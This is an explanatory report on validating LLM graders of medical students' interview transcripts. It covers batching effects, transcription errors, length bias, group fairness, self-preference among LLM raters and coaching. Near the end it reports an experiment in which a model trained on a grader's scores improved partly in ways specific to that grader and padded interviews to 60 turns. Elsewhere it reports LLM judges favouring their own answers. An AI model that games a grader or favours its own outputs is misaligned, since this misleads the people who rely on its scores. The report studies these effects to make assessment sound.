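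Overall accuracy hardly changed, because gains on some items offset losses on others. A batched grader could therefore pass validation even though its decisions about individual candidates depend partly on which other candidates are in the same prompt. Most of the effect came from the item's own position and the order of the other items, and a smaller part came from which other items were included. When Xie and Alanwar edited only the model's earlier verdicts or only the other items' texts, later decisions changed in both cases.

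When a model grades students in a batch, it can favour whoever comes first. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) had models rate how relevant passages of text were to a query. Claude Sonnet and Nova Pro gave much lower scores in batches than when they rated each passage alone, except at the front of the batch. GPT-4o showed only a slight effect, so a school can't assume that its model behaves like another.

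A majority vote over several orders helps only partly. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, a vote over nine orders of the same batch left more than half of the changed decisions in place. Even a majority over 15 different batches disagreed with single-item scoring on 8 to 18% of decisions. On an easy task, deciding whether a review was positive, reshuffling changed only 3 to 4% of decisions. Clear checklist items in interviews may be affected as little, and borderline items and empathy ratings are probably affected more. Nobody seems to have measured this.

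A school can test whether its grader's scores for a transcript depend on the other transcripts graded with it. It might score 60 transcripts one at a time, then in random groups of five, then regroup them at random and rescore them five more times. It should also rerun one set of groups unchanged to measure ordinary variation between runs. If pass or fail results change clearly more often between shuffles than between identical runs, the other transcripts or their order are affecting the scores.

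The same data can show whether the effect comes from position or from contrast with earlier interviews. For each transcript, the school subtracts the score given alone from the score given in the group. If the average difference is higher in first place than in fifth, position affects the score. If the difference tends to be lower after strong interviews and higher after weak ones, the grader shows a contrast effect. Shuffling makes this interpretation possible because it breaks any link between a candidate's ability and the candidates who come before.

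The simplest solution is to score one transcript per prompt. Xie and Alanwar recommend this for ambiguous items and note that caching the shared instructions recovers most of the extra cost. Batching saves less with interviews anyway, because it only avoids repeating the instructions and rubric, which together are usually shorter than the transcript of a 15-minute interview.

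## Errors that transcripts and agreement figures conceal

In Kishore's simulated study, scores averaged over three LLMs and four prompts met every threshold that Williamson and colleagues set for automated scoring. These LLM scores correlated at 0.88 with the average of three human raters, and the LLM and human mean scores were almost identical. But Kishore had built a fault into the data that raised the LLM scores for long answers, and none of the reliability or agreement figures revealed it.

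Real LLM graders can have similar faults, and so can human raters. Most of the tests for these faults work on both, so a school can avoid holding an LLM to a higher standard than its standardized patients.

### What the transcript leaves out

The Master Interview Rating Scale has 28 items, and *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* treats 26 of them as scorable from text. The other two cover the pace of the interview and non-verbal facilitation, such as eye contact. Text may still hold only part of the evidence for the 26. In the chest-pain station, for example, the only word available for scoring empathy was "okay". Time stamps would restore some information about pace, since software can use them to measure pauses and interruptions.

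For the two remaining items, the researchers gave the videos to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its scores tended to run opposite to the experts', with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.47. This is weak evidence about current models, because there were only ten recordings, the model dates from 2024, and the camera often showed one speaker at a time. There is little evidence from newer models. *Physical Examination Identification in Medical Education Videos* applies AI to OSCE videos to recognise physical examinations rather than to judge interviewing.

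Dhillon, Lee and Hu (2026), in *Evaluating the Pediatric Behavior Guidance of Students Based on Actual Clinical Transcripts*, tested how much raters miss when they read a transcript instead of watching the video. They used 40 videos of dental students treating children, which a faculty member had scored out of 20. A member of the research team scored the transcripts out of 15, leaving out the non-verbal items. Reading took 12 minutes on average, while the videos lasted 73.

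The paper reports an ICC of 0.83 between the video and transcript scores. Its confidence interval matches the formula for the average of two scores, and the ICC for a single score would be about 0.71. Some of the disagreement between video and transcript scores may come from a change of rater. Video scores with and without the non-verbal items agreed closely (ICC 0.98), but 15 of the 20 points are common to both versions. Based on the published figures, the non-verbal scores appear to have correlated at only about 0.6 with the verbal ones, and a halo effect may have inflated even that correlation.

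The loss of nonverbal behaviour from a transcript matters most when that behaviour is itself a symptom. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) points out that written dialogue hides signs of catatonia and intoxication, as well as the slowed movement that helps to distinguish depression from schizophrenia. For skills that people express mainly in words, the loss can be small, as it seems to have been for the transcript-only grader that Hasan and colleagues tested.

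### From a misheard word to a lost mark

Suppose the candidate in the chest-pain station asks, "Are you taking Eliquis?", a blood thinner, and the transcription software writes "Are you taking a liquid?" If the SP replies, "No, no blood thinners," the LLM grader can probably work out what the candidate asked. If the SP just says "No", the grader lacks that clue and marks "Asks about blood thinners" as not done.

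A lost negation can do more damage. The candidate sums up by saying, "So it doesn't come on when you're resting," and the software writes "does" instead of "doesn't". The candidate seems to have misunderstood the history and loses the mark for an accurate summary. Chest pain at rest is also more urgent than pain on exertion, so a reasonable plan to arrange tests soon may look dangerously slow and lose another mark. An expert who checked these scores against the same transcript would agree with both.

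Gao and colleagues did not record how often their software made such errors, either overall or for students with different accents. Their study therefore can't show how much of the disagreement between the LLM and the faculty came from transcription.

The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaces, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. At 5%, a 2,000-word interview contains about 100 errors. They may all be harmless, or a few may affect drug names and negations. A more useful test is to have someone correct a sample of transcripts against the audio, then run the same grader on both versions. If scores differ more often between the two versions than between repeated runs on the same transcript, transcription is causing grading errors.

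SPs' own errors are a realistic standard for judging transcription software. The SPs in Luck and Peabody's clinics failed to record 5% of what the doctors did, so software that lost one scorable question in 20 would do about as much damage as their lapses of memory, before counting the LLM's own mistakes. The SPs also gave credit for things the doctors had not done, which partly offset the omissions, whereas a question missing from the transcript nearly always counts against the candidate.

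### Length, stock phrases and exhaustive questioning

To test whether a grader rewards length more than people do, a researcher can subtract the human score from the LLM score for each interview and regress the difference on length:

LLM score − human score = a + b × length + error

If length is measured in standard deviations, b is the number of extra points the grader gives per standard deviation. Kishore estimated b at 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.32. If human raters scored two answers equally but one was 19 words (two standard deviations) longer, the LLMs would give the longer one nearly half a point more. The same regression works for anything a program can count, such as questions or stock phrases like "that must be difficult".

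A positive slope can appear even when the grader is not at fault. SPs may forget more of a long interview, in which case the LLM is right to give more ticks. Listening to the audio for disputed items would show whether they did. A grader that uses a wider range of scores than the humans do will also produce a slope, because better candidates often say more. Comparing correlations avoids this second problem, so a difference in range can't explain the gap in Kishore's data, where length correlated at 0.56 with the LLM scores and 0.38 with the human ones.

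A slope of zero can also mislead, since human raters may overvalue length as much as the grader does. Varying the length while keeping the content fixed avoids this problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 50 pairs of texts in which the longer one added elaboration but no new facts. Three LLM judges tended to prefer the padded version. When the longer text was more complete, they chose it 88 to 100% of the time, so they could still recognise substance.

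A test writer could insert stock phrases of empathy into an interview transcript where they don't respond to anything the patient has said. If the empathy score rises, the grader is rewarding the phrases. Actors could perform the original and altered versions for human raters, who might also score the altered version higher, or might hear that the empathy is insincere.

A detailed rubric may protect against a preference for length, but the evidence is mixed. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had LLMs answer 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then grade the answers, mostly with official answer keys. Answers from one model family were 2.3 times as long as those from the other, but the two families' average scores were nearly equal (0.868 and 0.875 of full marks). Lin concludes that the graders did not reward length. However, no person scored the answers,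 so the longer ones could have been worse and still received similar scores because the graders favored length.

Critics have long complained that checklists reward thoroughness over expertise, since an experienced doctor may need only a few well-chosen questions to reach a diagnosis. An LLM that applies such a checklist perfectly will reward exhaustive questioning, and so will an SP, so their scores will agree and the regression will not reveal the problem.

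In *Checklist Content on a Standardized Patient Assessment*, Boulet, van Zanten and colleagues (2008) asked five physicians which of 215 checklist items a doctor would need to reach a reasonable diagnosis. The items came from 11 cases in the examination that preceded Step 2 CS for international graduates. The physicians unanimously endorsed 167 items (78%). Their average kappa was only 0.21, partly because each endorsed most of the items.

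Dropping the other 48 items made little difference. The new scores correlated at 0.92 with the old ones, and the generalizability coefficient for 11 cases went from 0.62 to 0.61. A high correlation was to be expected, because even if the items were completely unrelated, a score based on 78% of them would correlate at about 0.88 with the full score. The nearly unchanged coefficient is better evidence that the dropped items added little. Neither result shows whether the checklist undervalues experts. To find out, a school would have to test experienced doctors alongside students and see whether the doctors score higher.

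### Unequal errors between groups of candidates

Suppose speech-recognition software loses 2% of the scorable questions from most candidates but 8% from those with an accent it handles badly. On a 40-item checklist scored out of 100, a candidate who asked about 30 items would lose 1.5 points at the 2% rate and 6 at the 8% rate. If one candidate in ten has the accent, the extra 4.5 points lower the overall average by only 0.45. Calibrating to the overall average would return about a tenth of those extra points to the candidates who lost them.

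The correlation with human scores would hardly change either. If the human scores had a standard deviation of 8 points and the grader's other errors had a standard deviation of 5, the correlation would fall from 0.85 to 0.84. But a loss of four points more than doubled the failure rate in the 200-candidate examination used earlier to illustrate version shifts.

Finding such a problem requires comparing the groups' average differences between LLM and human scores (LLM minus human). LLM scores alone are not enough, since the groups may differ in skill. The table shows roughly how many candidates are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between these averages, if the differences have a standard deviation of 5 points within each group.

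| Gap between groups | Total, two equal groups | Total, one candidate in ten in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 50 | 136 |
| 2 points | 196 | 545 |
| 1 point | 785 | 2,180 |

A school with few candidates in one group should therefore include all of that group and only a sample of the rest. Comparing rates of wrongful failure takes more data. To detect a difference between 10% in one group and 20% in the other, a school would need about 200 candidates from each group who deserved to pass.

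The same examiners should score candidates from both groups, because differences in how strictly examiners score could otherwise create a gap between the groups or hide one. This is a particular risk when comparing medical schools, since each may use its own examiners.

A gap shows that the LLM and the humans treat the groups differently, but not which of them is unfair. An SP can hear a student's accent and may react to it, but an LLM reading an accurate transcript can't. Researchers have asked for years whether SPs rate different groups fairly, and *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* cites studies of their empathy and communication ratings by students' ethnicity, gender and childhood language. Gao and colleagues want similar tests of LLM scores by accent, language proficiency and other differences.

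One way to find the source of score differences between accents is to have speakers with different accents record the same scripted interviews. Because the words are identical, any consistent difference in a transcript-based grader's checklist scores must come from transcription. Human raters can score the same recordings to show whether they are any fairer. Scripted interviews do not cover candidates who phrase things differently because of their first language or their school's teaching. For them, the school still needs to use real interviews and check disputed items against the audio.

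### Favouritism and abstention among LLM raters

An LLM may also favour its own answers. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), using five LLMs as medical students. Each filled in the missing term in 3,800 German medical questions. Ten physicians judged the answers, with all ten covering a core of 200 questions. Nine LLMs, including the five that had answered the questions, also judged the answers. The best LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus, compared with an average of 0.71 for one physician against the other nine.

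Four of the five student models accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than LLMs from other families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers 4 points less often. Models also favoured answers from other models in their family in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points.

Part of an evaluator's apparent preference for its own answers may be general leniency. An evaluator that accepted 10 points more of every model's answers would appear to favour itself by 10 points, because the measure includes only its own answers. Subtracting its leniency towards unrelated models would separate self-preference from general leniency. A model may also accept its own wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge to recognise the mistake.

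The size of the effect can't be applied to human candidates who answer aloud. The finding is more relevant if students draft their notes with an LLM from the same family as the grader. This is similar to an examiner scoring students he taught, who repeat his own phrases.

Philipp and colleagues also let raters abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two LLMs that agreed best with the physicians, never abstained in 19,000 ratings each. The two LLMs that abstained most, on 6.4% and 4.2% of answers, agreed with the physicians least, so frequent abstention is not a sign of a better grader.

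For interviews, the most useful way for an LLM grader to abstain would be to answer "cannot tell from the transcript", which would send the item to a person with access to the recording. This option helps only if the grader uses it for items it would otherwise get wrong. A developer can check this by also requiring a provisional score for those items and comparing the error rate of those scores with the error rate on the other items. An SP's checklist usually offers only "done" and "not done", so an SP who can't remember has to guess, as does an LLM grader that can't abstain.

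### Candidates who learn what the grader rewards

A validation study measures how well a grader works for the candidates who took part. Once students practise with the grader, they can learn which habits earn points, and the same score may then mean something different.

Schmidgall and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case in which the candidate was an AI system. They trained a small Gemini model to conduct psychiatric interviews, using a larger Gemini model's scores as the reward. Psychiatrists then played patients for the trained and untrained versions. Other psychiatrists scored the transcripts and preferred the trained version in 46 of 60 pairs, so training it to score well with the grader had also made it a better interviewer.

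The grader favored the trained version more strongly than the psychiatrists did. It preferred that version in 55 of the same 60 pairs, and the standardized gain was 1.48 by its scores and 0.71 by theirs. Comparing the standardized gains exaggerates the difference, because random variation in the psychiatrists' scores makes their gain smaller.

In a separate test on 127 simulated interviews, the Gemini grader gave the untrained system 0.29 out of 1 and the trained one 0.56. A GPT model that had played no part in the training gave them 0.28 and 0.44. The graders differed mainly on the trained system, which had learned from Gemini's scores, so some of the improvement was probably specific to that grader. However, a GPT model that rarely gives high scores would produce the same pattern.

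With no limit on turns, the trained system also took a median of 60 turns per interview with the psychiatrists, compared with 8 for the untrained one. A student who tried to ask everything in a 15-minute station would run out of time.

There is less evidence about students. The overall score of SOPHIE's participants rose from 0.40 to 0.47 between their two conversations, and the feedback they received in between may partly explain the rise. Hasan and colleagues had no control group, and they list a better understanding of the scoring framework among the possible reasons. Gao's students could practice as much as they liked with an LLM patient before the study. The regression used for length could be repeated with the number of practice sessions instead, to see whether the LLM grader gave frequent users more credit than the faculty did.

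Candidates have long studied their examiners, and some may have passed on details of the stations in the five-day OSCE described earlier. An LLM grader is easier to study if students can use it at home, where they can try different phrases and see how the score changes.

To detect coaching, a school has to have trained raters keep scoring a random sample of new interviews, and track the average gap between LLM and human scores. Rescoring an anchor set will not detect it, because those interviews stay the same when candidates change. With 100 sampled interviews a year and a standard deviation of 5 points in the differences between LLM and human scores, the school would have about an 80% chance of detecting a two-point increase in the gap from one year to the next. The raters should also rescore some old recordings to check whether they have become stricter themselves.

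If the gap grows, lowering everyone's score by the average increase would be unfair to candidates who had never practised with the grader. The school should look at the interviews with the largest gaps, find out what in them raises the LLM's scores, and change the rubric. It then needs to validate the revised grader.
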